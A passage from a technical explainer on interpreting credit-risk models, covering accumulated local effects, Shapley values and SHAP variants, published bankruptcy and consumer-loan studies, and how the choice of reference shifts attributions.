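| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each of the three columns correctly measures a different quantity. Partial dependence is the average score if every firm had this x₁ and kept its own x₂. At x₁ = 1, that average includes firms with an x₂ of 0.05, a combination that no actual firm has. The conditional average is the average score of the firms that actually have this x₁, whichever ratio is responsible for that score. Accumulated local effects measure how much small changes in x₁ alter the scores of firms already near each value, and add up those effects from the bottom of the range. Only partial dependence requires scoring firms at ratios far from their own, because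 the conditional average leaves every firm as it is and accumulated local effects move x₁ by no more than the width of a bin.

Adding the centred accumulated curves for both ratios to the average score of 1/3 gives x₁², the right score for every real firm. The same sum with centred partial dependence curves gives x₁ − 1/6, which is 1/6 too low for the most indebted firms.

In this example we know the formula everywhere, so partial dependence describes it correctly even where there are no firms. A trained model has to extrapolate there. Apley tested this with 200 simulated cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the accumulated curves were close to the true line and the true parabola. Partial dependence was much too high at low values of x₁, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x₁ is low and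 x₂ is high. The conditional averages for the two variables were almost identical, and both were wrong. Apley then added noise and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The accumulated curves were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Partial dependence does not always fail as it did in these simulations, which were built to make it fail. Apley also fitted a boosted model of 6,000 trees to US census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The two methods gave nearly identical curves for this model, but each partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes to compute and each accumulated local effects curve took about 9 seconds.

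Comparisons of partial dependence and accumulated local effects on credit data are hard to find. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, plots both because age and time in a job are correlated, so partial dependence would include young workers with implausibly long tenure. A lender can easily do the same. If the curves agree, extrapolation is probably not distorting the partial dependence much.

Both kinds of curve depend on how a model divides an effect between near-duplicate variables. The three models in the previous section, x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 2x₁ − x₂, make the same predictions whenever the two ratios are equal, but both methods give x₁ a slope of 1 in the first model, 1/2 in the second and 2 in the third. In the third model they also give x₂ a slope of −1. Each curve describes its model correctly, but a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion about firms, such as that more debt makes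 them safer.

### What accumulated local effects leave out

The analyst has to choose the number of bins. Apley used 500 for the census data, or about 60 people per bin. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses 20 to explain a model of the time until an event. With few bins, each borrower's value changes by a large amount, and the model is extrapolating again. With a single bin, every borrower moves from the lowest value to the highest, and the total rise equals that of partial dependence. Adding bins leaves fewer borrowers in each, which makes the averages noisier. An error in one bin also shifts the rest of the curve to its right, because the curve is a running sum.

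Bins with equal numbers of borrowers become very wide where data are sparse, as in the extreme tails of company accounts. In the Italian data used in *Lost in a black-box?* (Crosato, Liberati and Repetto, 2023), the profit margins of surviving firms run from −87,700 to 141,300, with a median of 2.7. With 20 such bins, the top one would hold 5% of firms and stretch to the maximum, so the model would have to predict for most of those firms at a margin far above their own. The damage is limited for a tree ensemble, because its predictions stop changing after its last split, but a neural network's predictions may keep changing.

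Averaging within bins hides interactions, just as averaging over everyone does. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues where x₂ had opposite effects on two halves of the cases, the accumulated curve would also be nearly flat, since each bin contains both halves. Apley offers a version for pairs of variables, but it is easy to misread because it shows only what is left after removing each variable's own curve. In the census data, the surface for 75-year-olds fell by 0.5 as weekly hours rose from 35 to 80, but their predicted log-odds of a high income rose by about 0.6 once the main curve for hours was added back. Some cells of the surface contained no people. Apley warns against interpreting the single-variable curves on their own when interactions are strong.

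Finally, an accumulated curve does not explain individual cases. Each borrower contributes to only one bin, so an analyst cannot split the curve into one line per borrower. If a firm with both ratios at 0.9 cut x₁ to 0.5, its own score would fall by 0.36, from 0.81 to 0.45. But over that range the accumulated curve falls by 0.28, partial dependence by 0.20 and the conditional average by 0.56. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on models that forecast default, uses accumulated local effects to show the shape of a relationship and Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to explain individual predictions.

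### Failing firms in Italian manufacturing

Crosato and colleagues applied accumulated local effects to data on 105,058 small and medium-sized Italian manufacturers, of which 1,807 (1.72%) failed. They used nine variables from the 2016 accounts to predict failure in 2017, counting bankruptcy, liquidation, unpaid debts and insolvency proceedings as failure. They compared XGBoost and a neural network with logistic regression, probit, and BGEVA, an additive model based on an extreme-value distribution. They trained all five models on 70% of the firms, after randomly removing surviving firms to balance the two groups. The table gives results on the remaining 30%, and then AUCs when 20% or 10% of the firms were held back instead.

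| Model | Failures identified | Survivors identified | AUC, 30% held back | AUC, 20% | AUC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.1% | 71.9% | 0.843 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Neural network | 69.4% | 82.9% | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.827 |
| BGEVA | 75.2% | 72.7% | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Logistic regression | 74.5% | 73.6% | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| Probit | 73.8% | 73.7% | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.815 |

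XGBoost ranked firms best with every split. The neural network's advantage over logistic regression was less consistent, and it did worse than logistic regression when 20% of the data was held back. In the main test set of 522 failed and 31,518 surviving firms, XGBoost identified about 40 more failures than logistic regression but also raised about 540 more false alarms. Only about one in 22 of the firms XGBoost flagged went on to fail.

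The curves of the two black-box models agreed on some variables and not on others:

| Variable | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | Sharp fall in risk as losses turn to profits, then flat | Same |
| Sales | Falls abruptly near €100,000 and again near €316,000 | Falls smoothly |
| Solvency ratio (equity over total assets) | Falls, then levels off above zero | Falls without levelling off |
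| Employees | Falls at around five | Little effect |
| Total assets | Flat | Rises |
| Cash flow | Little effect | Falls |
| Return on capital employed | Little effect | Rises slightly |

The step in profit margin is the most useful finding. Profit margin was the most important variable in both black-box models, yet it was not statistically significant in any of the three benchmarks. One likely reason is that a single coefficient cannot represent a step at zero in a variable that runs from −87,700 to 141,300. A scorecard that sorted firms into bands by profit margin, as lenders usually do, could have captured the step. Crosato and colleagues did not test one, so part of XGBoost's advantage may come from how they set up the benchmarks.

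The sales thresholds are less precise than they look. The higher one, €316,000, is about 10^5.5, which suggests that it was read off a logarithmic axis rather than taken from an exact split point in the trees.

Crosato and colleagues also drew the curves for the benchmarks, which are informative even though readers can interpret the coefficients directly. In the logistic regression, one extra percentage point of solvency multiplies the odds of failure by 0.973, which looks close to no effect. But the curve makes it easy to see that over 50 points the odds fall by about three quarters.

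The heights of the curves are not realistic probabilities of failure, because balancing the training data made failure look far more common than it is. The mean squared error of XGBoost's predicted probabilities was 0.146 when it trained on the balanced data, compared with 0.019 when it trained on all the firms. The direction of a curve and the location of its jumps are safer to use.

The study covers one country, one sector and one year, and leaves out economic conditions. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) used accounts from 2015 to 2024 for 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms in many sectors, and added regional growth, inflation and lending rates. Machine learning again outperformed logistic regression. They explained their models with extracted rules instead of curves, so the Italian thresholds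 for sales and staff still need to be tested on other years.

### Spotting implausible shapes

Validators can compare each curve with what they know about borrowers. Friedman did this with a model of household income fitted to 9,409 questionnaires, found no surprises in the curves, and took that as a sign that the model was reasonable. In the Italian study, however, the neural network's curve shows risk rising with total assets, although the median failed firm had assets of €526,000 and the median survivor €1,194,000. Crosato and colleagues call their result anomalous.

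A validator would first check whether there are data under the suspicious part of the curve. Friedman's plots show where the data lie with a tick mark at each decile. In a wine-quality model that Goldstein and colleagues examined, predictions for wines low in alcohol turned upward at high pH, but the data contained no such wines, and the upturn was probably carried over from the trend for stronger wines. If the partial dependence curve has the odd shape but the accumulated local effects curve does not, extrapolation or an interaction is the likely cause. The Italian curve already uses accumulated local effects, so extrapolation is a less likely explanation for its shape.

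An odd curve may also come from an overlapping variable. Total assets and sales both measure size, but in the neural network one raises predicted risk while the other lowers it, much as in the model 2x₁ − x₂. Crosato and colleagues suspect that the two effects don't offset each other correctly, and they link this to the low share of failures the network identifies. That low share is weak evidence, because the network also correctly classified the most survivors, and a lower cut-off would have caught more failures. A better test would be to raise sales and assets together, in the proportions found in real firms, and see whether predicted risk falls. If it does, the network treats larger firms as safer overall, and the odd curve matters mainly for firms with large assets and small sales.

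There may also be an economic explanation. Crosato and colleagues mention one from earlier research, that creditors pursue firms with large assets because there is more to recover. But people can usually come up with an explanation for an odd curve after seeing it, so validators do better to write down the direction they expect before they see it.

A plausible average curve can hide implausible effects for some borrowers, so it isn't enough to justify approving a model. If higher utilisation adds 1 to the log-odds of default for nine borrowers in ten and subtracts 2 for the tenth, the average effect is an increase of 0.7, which looks plausible even though predicted risk falls for one borrower in ten as they run up card debt. Only the individual curves would show this. Developers who find such a reversal can drop the variable, combine it with an overlapping one, or retrain the model with a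 monotonic constraint, which prevents predicted risk from falling for any borrower as utilisation rises.

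## Shapley values and how SHAP computes them

Unlike importance rankings and average curves, SHAP can explain a single prediction. It compares an applicant with a reference, which can be another applicant or a whole group, and splits the gap between the two predictions into one amount per variable, called an attribution. The rule for splitting the gap comes from a game theory problem that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953.

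### Sharing a joint gain

Shapley wanted to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game. His paper, *A value for n-person games* (Cambridge University Press reprint, 2009), deals with games in which players can form groups and each group can secure a known payoff.

Suppose Ann could earn 10 working alone, Ben could earn 20, and the two could earn 50 together. If Ann starts and Ben joins, Ann brings in 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he brings in 20 and Ann adds 30. Shapley's solution gives each player the average of what they add over all possible orders, so Ann gets 20 and Ben gets 30.

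For n players, let v(S) be the payoff of group S, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. Player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings of the players in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. The second bracket is the amount i adds when it joins S.

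Only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full group N, so Σφᵢ = v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
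- Additivity: if the same players play two games, v and w, their values in the combined game are the sums of their values in each. That is, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley himself listed three axioms, because his version of efficiency also covered null players, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* shows.

### From players to variables

In a default model, the variables are the players and the prediction is the payoff. v(S) is difficult to define because a model trained on 18 variables needs a value for all 18, whereas Ann can work without Ben. The method therefore needs a rule for handling "absent" variables.

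One rule is to train a separate model for every group of variables. According to *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague did this in 2009. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later kept a single trained model and averaged its predictions over sampled values of the absent variables, which avoids retraining and explains the model in use.

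Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one amount per variable. They define v(S) as the model's expected prediction for someone who shares the applicant's values for the variables in S. That expectation is hard to estimate, so they usually approximate it by drawing the variables outside S independently of those in S.

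The simplest rule uses one reference applicant. Variables in S take the applicant's values and the others take the reference's values. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result baseline Shapley. With x for the applicant, r for the reference and f for the model,

v(S) = f(x for variables in S, r for the rest) − f(r)

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(r). The example below uses this rule, and the next section shows how a different reference changes the attributions.

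### The refused applicant

In the small credit model, the log-odds of default are s = −3 + 1.5d + 2uh, where d indicates a recent delinquency, u high utilisation and h a short history. The refused applicant has all three, so s = 0.5. The reference applicant has none, so s = −3, which leaves a difference of 3.5 to explain.

Start from the reference and switch one variable at a time to the applicant's value. In the order utilisation, history, delinquency, s goes from −3 to −3, then to −1, then to 0.5. Utilisation adds nothing, history adds 2 and delinquency adds 1.5. If history comes before utilisation, history adds nothing and utilisation adds 2. Three variables have six possible orders:

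| Order | Utilisation adds | History adds | Delinquency adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, h, d | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| h, u, d | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| u, d, h | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| h, d, u | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| d, u, h | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| d, h, u | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The attributions are 1.5 for delinquency, 1 for utilisation and 1 for history, which add up to 3.5.

Delinquency adds 1.5 in every order, so its attribution describes a real effect in the model. Utilisation and history each add either 0 or 2, depending on the order, but each receives an attribution of 1 because symmetry requires them to share their joint effect equally. Someone who saw only the three attributions could reasonably conclude that lowering utilisation would reduce this applicant's log-odds by 1, when it would reduce them by 2.

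### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

The attributions change if we split the gap in the probability of default (PD) instead of the gap in log-odds. PD is 4.7% for the reference and 62.2% for the applicant, a gap of about 57.5 percentage points. Delinquency adds 13.5 points if it comes first and 35.4 if it comes last. Averaging over the six orders gives about 21 points for delinquency and 18 each for utilisation and history.

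Some software users take a shortcut. Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking*, compute attributions in log-odds and then rescale them so that they add up to the gap in PD. They argue that probabilities are easier for applicants and loan officers to understand, which is probably true, but rescaled values aren't the Shapley values of the PD. A lender could also explain the decision itself, coded 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. The four choices give these results for the same applicant:

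| Quantity split | Delinquency | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| PD | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| PD, by rescaling log-odds | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Decision | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Delinquency has the largest attribution for the log-odds and the PD, but zero for the decision, because the lender refuses anyone with both high utilisation and a short history. An attribution therefore means little unless the lender states which scale it used. A later section discusses whether the largest values count as the legal reasons for a refusal.

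### Exact values and KernelSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires v(S) for every group of variables, and n variables have 2ⁿ groups. The small model has 8 groups. A model with 18 variables has 262,144, and if the reference is a group of 100 borrowers, explaining one applicant takes about 26 million predictions. *Scaling up SME's credit scoring scope with LightGBM* (Lextrait, 2021) described French companies with nearly 450 variables, and the number of groups for 450 variables has 136 digits.

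Most general-purpose estimators therefore use a sample. One way is to draw random orders, add the variables in each order as in the table above, and average each variable's contributions. More orders make the estimate steadier, but two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different attributions.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression instead:

1. Draw a sample of groups of variables.
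2. For each group, run the model with the applicant's values for the variables in the group and reference values for the rest.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts these outputs from a set of 0s and 1s, where 1 means that the variable was in the group.
4. Read the attributions off the regression's coefficients.

With n variables, the weight on a group of size k is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

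where C(n, k) is the number of groups of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, which forces the attributions to add up exactly to the gap. With 15 variables, a group of one gets a weight of 0.067 and a group of seven gets 0.00004. Very small and very large groups count most because they come closest to showing what a variable does alone, or on top of everything else.

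In the small model, each of the six partial groups has a weight of 1/3, so this is an ordinary regression whose coefficients must add up to a fixed total. The coefficients are 1, 1 and 1.5, the same as the averages over orders. Lundberg and Lee prove that the two calculations always agree when the regression includes every group. They also report that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than random sampling for similar accuracy.

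The regression resembles LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to nearby cases. LIME's weights are set by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that they do not produce Shapley values.

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that KernelSHAP and direct sampling both work by weighting the model's outputs for random groups of features. FastSHAP and the paper's own method, SimSHAP, are faster because they train a separate neural network to predict the attributions, and then need only one pass through it per case. That network is also a black box, so a lender using either method would want to check a sample of its attributions against slower methods.

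### TreeSHAP

The structure of tree ensembles makes most of this work unnecessary. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, sends every group of variables down each tree at the same time. If a split uses a variable in the group, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch; otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

One tree in the small model splits on utilisation and then on history, and returns 2 if the applicant has both risk factors. For the group that contains only history, the algorithm follows both branches of the utilisation split. If 30% of the training borrowers had high utilisation, it gives the high-utilisation branch a weight of 30% and the other 70%. On the high-utilisation branch, it takes the applicant's side of the history split and reaches the leaf worth 2. The other branch returns 0, so the value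 of the group is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6.

A tree uses only a few variables on the way to each leaf, so many groups of variables lead to the same leaf by the same route. The algorithm keeps a running count of these groups and their Shapley weights instead of treating each group separately, so computing time grows polynomially with the size of the trees rather than doubling with every extra variable.

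TreeSHAP then adds up the attributions from all the trees. Additivity justifies this step because boosted models sum their trees' outputs and random forests average them.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error. One version compares the applicant with the training borrowers as each tree sorted them, rather than with the all-clear applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg described the implicit assumption in an email as "the distribution generated by the tree". Another version uses values from a reference group that the analyst supplies. Two analysts can therefore run TreeSHAP on the same model and get different attributions for the same applicant.

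### Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP

Neural networks have no branches to follow, but they do have gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input changes. Integrated Gradients moves every variable gradually and simultaneously from the reference to the applicant and adds up the effects along the way. For variable i, with α running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant, the attribution is

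(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The three yes-or-no variables in the small model can be treated as numbers that move from 0 to 1. At point α on the path, the gradient of s with respect to utilisation is 2h = 2α, which averages 1 over the path. The gradient with respect to history also averages 1, and the gradient with respect to delinquency is always 1.5. The attributions therefore match the Shapley values.

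Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley usually differ for more complicated functions. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero for both. The total to divide between the inputs is 216. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while baseline Shapley assigns 170 and 46. Each method satisfies its own list of axioms, so neither split is wrong.

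Integrated Gradients doesn't work on tree ensembles. A tree's prediction is flat between splits and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. On credit data, the path from the baseline to the applicant also passes through unrealistic inputs, such as an applicant who is 40% delinquent.

Deep SHAP, another method for neural networks, splits the prediction among the nodes of the last layer and then works backwards one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi object that its results depend on how the network arranges a calculation. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃, with all three inputs at 1 and a reference value of 0 for each. A network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gives 1/4 to each of them and 1/2 to x₃, while one that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 to each of the others. The two networks make identical predictions, but neither result matches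 the Shapley values of the whole function, which are 1/3 for each input.

### From single predictions to rankings and plots

Analysts also use SHAP for global explanations. They compute attributions for many borrowers and average the absolute values for each variable. In the permutation example, 20% of applicants have a recent delinquency and 3% have both high utilisation and a short history. With those shares and the all-clear reference, the small model's averages are 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 for delinquency and 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 each for utilisation and history length.

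This ranking measures how far a variable moves the predictions, whether or not that makes them more accurate. Unlike permutation importance, it does not use the borrowers' actual outcomes, so a variable can rank high even if the model has used it to fit noise.

A summary plot has one row per variable and one dot per borrower in each row, placed horizontally by its signed attribution and coloured by the value of the variable. If high values of utilisation cluster on the right and low values on the left, the model associates high utilisation with higher risk. A dependence plot shows one variable in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. Borrowers with the same value but different attributions appear as a vertical spread, which partial dependence would average away. The spread is a sign of interactions, and colouring the dots by a second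 variable can help identify them.

### A Norwegian bank's consumer loans

de Lange, Melsom and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Credit Assessment in Banks*, applied TreeSHAP to unsecured consumer loans at a medium-sized Norwegian bank. They had about four years of data on 13,969 customers, including 13 million records of daily account balances. A customer counted as a defaulter after falling 90 days behind within the following 12 months, and 8.8% did so.

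Their benchmark was the bank's own logistic regression, which sorts six variables into bands. Against it they tested a LightGBM model, a form of gradient boosting, with 18 variables, several of them summaries of the customer's balance over the last three months. They also trained a second LightGBM model on the bank's six variables, without the bands. The results are for 40% of customers, whom they held back from training:

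| Model | Variables | AUC | Defaulters identified at a 10% PD cut-off | Share of flagged customers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's logistic regression | 6 | 0.82 | 94.3% | 12.5% |
| LightGBM | 6 | 0.89 | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| LightGBM | 18 | 0.96 | 94.9% | 28.5% |

At that cut-off, the full model caught about as many defaulters as the bank's model but raised 1,170 false alarms instead of 3,255. About half of the gain in AUC came from changing the method and dropping the bands, and the rest came with the extra variables.

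An AUC of 0.96 is very high for consumer credit, and may be partly due to how the researchers built the dataset. They used each customer's last available record, which for a defaulter is the last one before default. The balances of someone about to fall 90 days behind may already show signs of trouble, so the test is easier than predicting default up to a year ahead. Using these late records also favours the full model, because the bank's regression had no balance variables.

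The variables with the largest average absolute SHAP values were the standard deviation of the account balance over three months, the share of the loan still outstanding, and the length of the customer relationship. The outstanding share and its one-month change ranked highest by LightGBM's gain importance, while the lowest balance, the standard deviation and the one-month change ranked highest by its split count.

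Beyond the ranking, the dependence plots show how predicted risk changed with the variables' values. Predicted risk rose steadily as the standard deviation of the balance went from about 2,000 to 30,000 kroner. Customer relationships shorter than about four years raised predicted risk, and those longer than about twelve years lowered it a lot. Drawing more than about 70% of available credit raised predicted risk for customers whose accounts had stayed positive for only short periods and lowered it for those whose accounts had stayed positive for long periods.

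This interaction makes some individual explanations surprising. One customer had slightly overdrawn their credit lines, and the model counted that in their favour because their account had been positive for so long. de Lange and colleagues treat this as a strength of LightGBM, since logistic regression would have missed the combination. The pattern could equally be an accident of the data, and the attribution can't show which, because it describes only the model.

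The scale also matters in another customer's plot, which starts from an "expected" PD of 0.9% and rises to 58.8%, with the length of the longest positive spell adding about 17 percentage points. But 8.8% of customers defaulted, nearly ten times the starting value. The researchers probably averaged the log-odds and then converted the result to a PD, which gives a lower figure than averaging the PDs.

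The same group found a much smaller advantage at Sparebanken Møre, a Norwegian savings bank. Melsom and colleagues used 50,000 monthly records, mostly from mortgage customers, with a default rate of 2%. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.927 for logistic regression. Deposits, arrears and wealth had the largest attributions. A yes-or-no variable for households was important in the logistic regression but had no attribution in LightGBM. The analysts had derived it for the regression from codes in the sector variable, so LightGBM could get the same information from sector.

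Lextrait trained LightGBM on the balance sheets of 400,000 French firms and reached an AUC of 0.92. SHAP ranked leverage ratios as the strongest predictors of failure, ahead of profitability and liquidity, in line with earlier research on small firms.

### What the axioms justify

Both Norwegian studies justify SHAP partly by uniqueness, arguing that any method not based on Shapley values must violate a desirable property. Shapley's proof establishes uniqueness only for a given v. A lender must choose v by choosing the output to explain, the reference and the rule for absent variables. Each combination defines a different game with its own unique Shapley values, and the table of four scales above already includes several such games.

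Lundberg and Lee's theorem includes this condition, since it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for the rule about absent variables. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one method because many games are possible. They also find an error in the proof. Lundberg and Lee say that symmetry follows from their other properties, but adding variables in one fixed order also satisfies those properties without guaranteeing symmetry. In the small model, the fixed order u, h, d gives history 2 and utilisation 0. The error doesn't affect Shapley values, which do satisfy symmetry, but symmetry has to be a separate assumption.

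The axioms also apply to v, not directly to the model. If v depends on correlations in the data, a variable that the model never uses can get a non-zero attribution without violating the null-player axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating their axioms for the model itself. One requires that if predicted risk never falls as a variable rises, the variable's attribution must not fall either. They prove that, for a given reference, only baseline Shapley satisfies all their axioms. If this monotonicity axiom is replaced with one about proportional shares, only Integrated Gradients satisfies them all. Uniqueness therefore also depends on which axioms one finds convincing.

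Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend on grounds of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and point out that without it one could give null players zero and split the total equally among the others. In the small model, each variable would then get 3.5/3, or about 1.17, and the explanation would no longer show that delinquency has a larger effect of its own. Additivity rules this out. It seems reasonable for boosted trees in log-odds, because the model is a sum of its trees, but it is harder to justify on the PD scale, where the model is not.

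Kumar and colleagues also show that attributions can be uninformative when a model multiplies variables. If the variables are independent and all average zero, each gets an equal share of the prediction, however extreme its own value. Attributions also don't show what would happen if a variable changed further. In their example, f = 2 − (x − 1)² and x averages 0 with a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2, but the output is already at its maximum, so raising x would lower it.

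*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, even when Shapley values are computed exactly, a variable that makes no difference to a prediction can get a larger value than a relevant one, and a relevant variable can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further proofs of this kind.

A variable that does not affect the decision on an applicant can still get a non-zero Shapley value. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy, or who has both high utilisation and a short history. An applicant has a recent bankruptcy, high utilisation and a long history. The bankruptcy alone is enough for refusal, and even without it, utilisation would not matter because the applicant's history is long. If the reference is the average of all eight possible applicants, the attributions are 0.42 for bankruptcy, 0.04 for utilisation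 and −0.08 for history. Utilisation gets a positive value because high utilisation makes a refusal more likely when nothing else is known about the applicant.

The value 0.04 correctly answers a question about average changes in expectation. But a refused applicant would more naturally ask which facts led to the refusal, and the axioms do not guarantee an answer to that. The proofs show only that such cases exist, so researchers must measure how often they occur in real credit models.

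## References and correlated variables in SHAP

A SHAP value depends on the reference as well as on the applicant. In the previous section, the refused applicant had high utilisation, a short history and a recent delinquency, and the reference had none of these. Delinquency had a SHAP value of 1.5, and utilisation and history had values of 1 each.

Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with an approved borrower who has a short history but neither of the other risk factors. This borrower's PD is also 4.7%, so the gap in log-odds is still 3.5. History gets 0, because both people have a short one. Utilisation gets 2, because it always combines with a short history, and delinquency still gets 1.5. The top reason changes from delinquency to utilisation, although the model and the applicant are the same. If the reference borrower has only high utilisation, history gets 2 and becomes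 the top reason.

### Profiles, populations and near-misses

A lender can also use a group as the reference by computing the attributions against each member and averaging them. The table uses the population from the permutation example as the reference. In that population, 30% of applicants have high utilisation, 10% have a short history and 20% have a recent delinquency, and these three traits are independent.

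| Reference | Average PD | Utilisation | History | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One profile: no risk factors | 4.7% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One profile: short history only | 4.7% | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One profile: high utilisation only | 4.7% | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All applicants | 8.2% | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Approved applicants | 7.4% | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Approved applicants nearest the cut-off | 18.2% | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0 |

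With the whole population as the reference, SHAP explains why the applicant is riskier than average, and delinquency ranks just ahead of history. If the reference excludes the 3% of applicants whom the lender refuses, history ranks first. If the reference is only the approved applicants nearest the cut-off, delinquency's SHAP value drops to 0, because those applicants all have a recent delinquency too. A refused applicant probably wants to know how they differ from people who only just got credit, and this last comparison comes closest to showing that.

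Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), from the US bank Wells Fargo, report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that lenders who use a single reference profile commonly give it the best or nearly best value of every variable. Nair and colleagues consider the median or another percentile more reasonable. If the reference has the longest credit history in the data, almost everyone's history looks short by comparison.

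Another option for the reference is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which indicates the smallest changes needed. But the lender only estimates where that point lies, and each applicant gets a different reference, which is hard to explain to several customers. Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference, so it doesn't help a lender choose one.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of references matters in their simulated credit-bureau population. They fitted an XGBoost model, set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. For each refusal they used 50 references, all approved applicants within 0.3 log-odds of the cut-off. In one version they drew the 50 at random from that band, and in the other they picked the 50 that shared a leaf with the refused applicant in the most trees.

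In this simulation, switching from random to similar references changed which variable had the largest attribution for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for default changed it for only about 7%, and replacing XGBoost with LightGBM or CatBoost changed it for 3% to 6%.

One refused applicant was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit and had an account at least 90 days past due. The random references also used 53% on average, but only 54% of them had any delinquency. SHAP therefore attributed 1.87 to delinquency and −0.07 to revolving credit (limit, balance and utilisation together). The similar references all had a delinquency but used only 27% on average, so SHAP attributed 1.14 to revolving credit and 0.61 to delinquency. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in attributions was unusually large.

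The example also shows that the more closely the references match an applicant in one variable, the less that variable can contribute to the explanation. Similar references are therefore not automatically fairer, since a lender could remove an awkward reason from the explanation by choosing references that match the applicant in that variable. US rules mention comparisons both with applicants near the passing score and with all applicants, as a later section explains.

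### Two ways to fill in absent variables

A group reference raises a second question when variables are correlated. To find v(S), the payoff for a set S of variables, the method keeps the applicant's values for S and needs values for the rest. There are two main ways to supply them:

- Interventional: take the other variables from the reference group as they come, whatever the applicant's values for S. With x for the applicant and R for a random member of the group, v(S) is the average of f(x for S, R for the rest).
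- Conditional: use only people who share the applicant's values for S. Here v(S) is the average of f(R) among members whose R equals x on S.

Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". The two give the same values when the variables are independent. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP is conditional, but their usual approximation is interventional.

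Suppose a risk model's output is a single leverage ratio, f = x₁, and the data also contain x₂, which always equals x₁. Both variables average 0.5 across firms, and both are 0.9 for the firm being explained.

| Known variables | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two treatments differ only in the row for x₂. Under the interventional treatment, knowing x₂ does not change the prediction, because x₁ still comes from a random firm. Under the conditional treatment, knowing that x₂ is 0.9 implies that x₁ is 0.9 too. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional attributions of 0.4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and conditional attributions of 0.2 for each.

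The three models from the permutation section, which make the same predictions for every real firm, give:

| Model | Interventional: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
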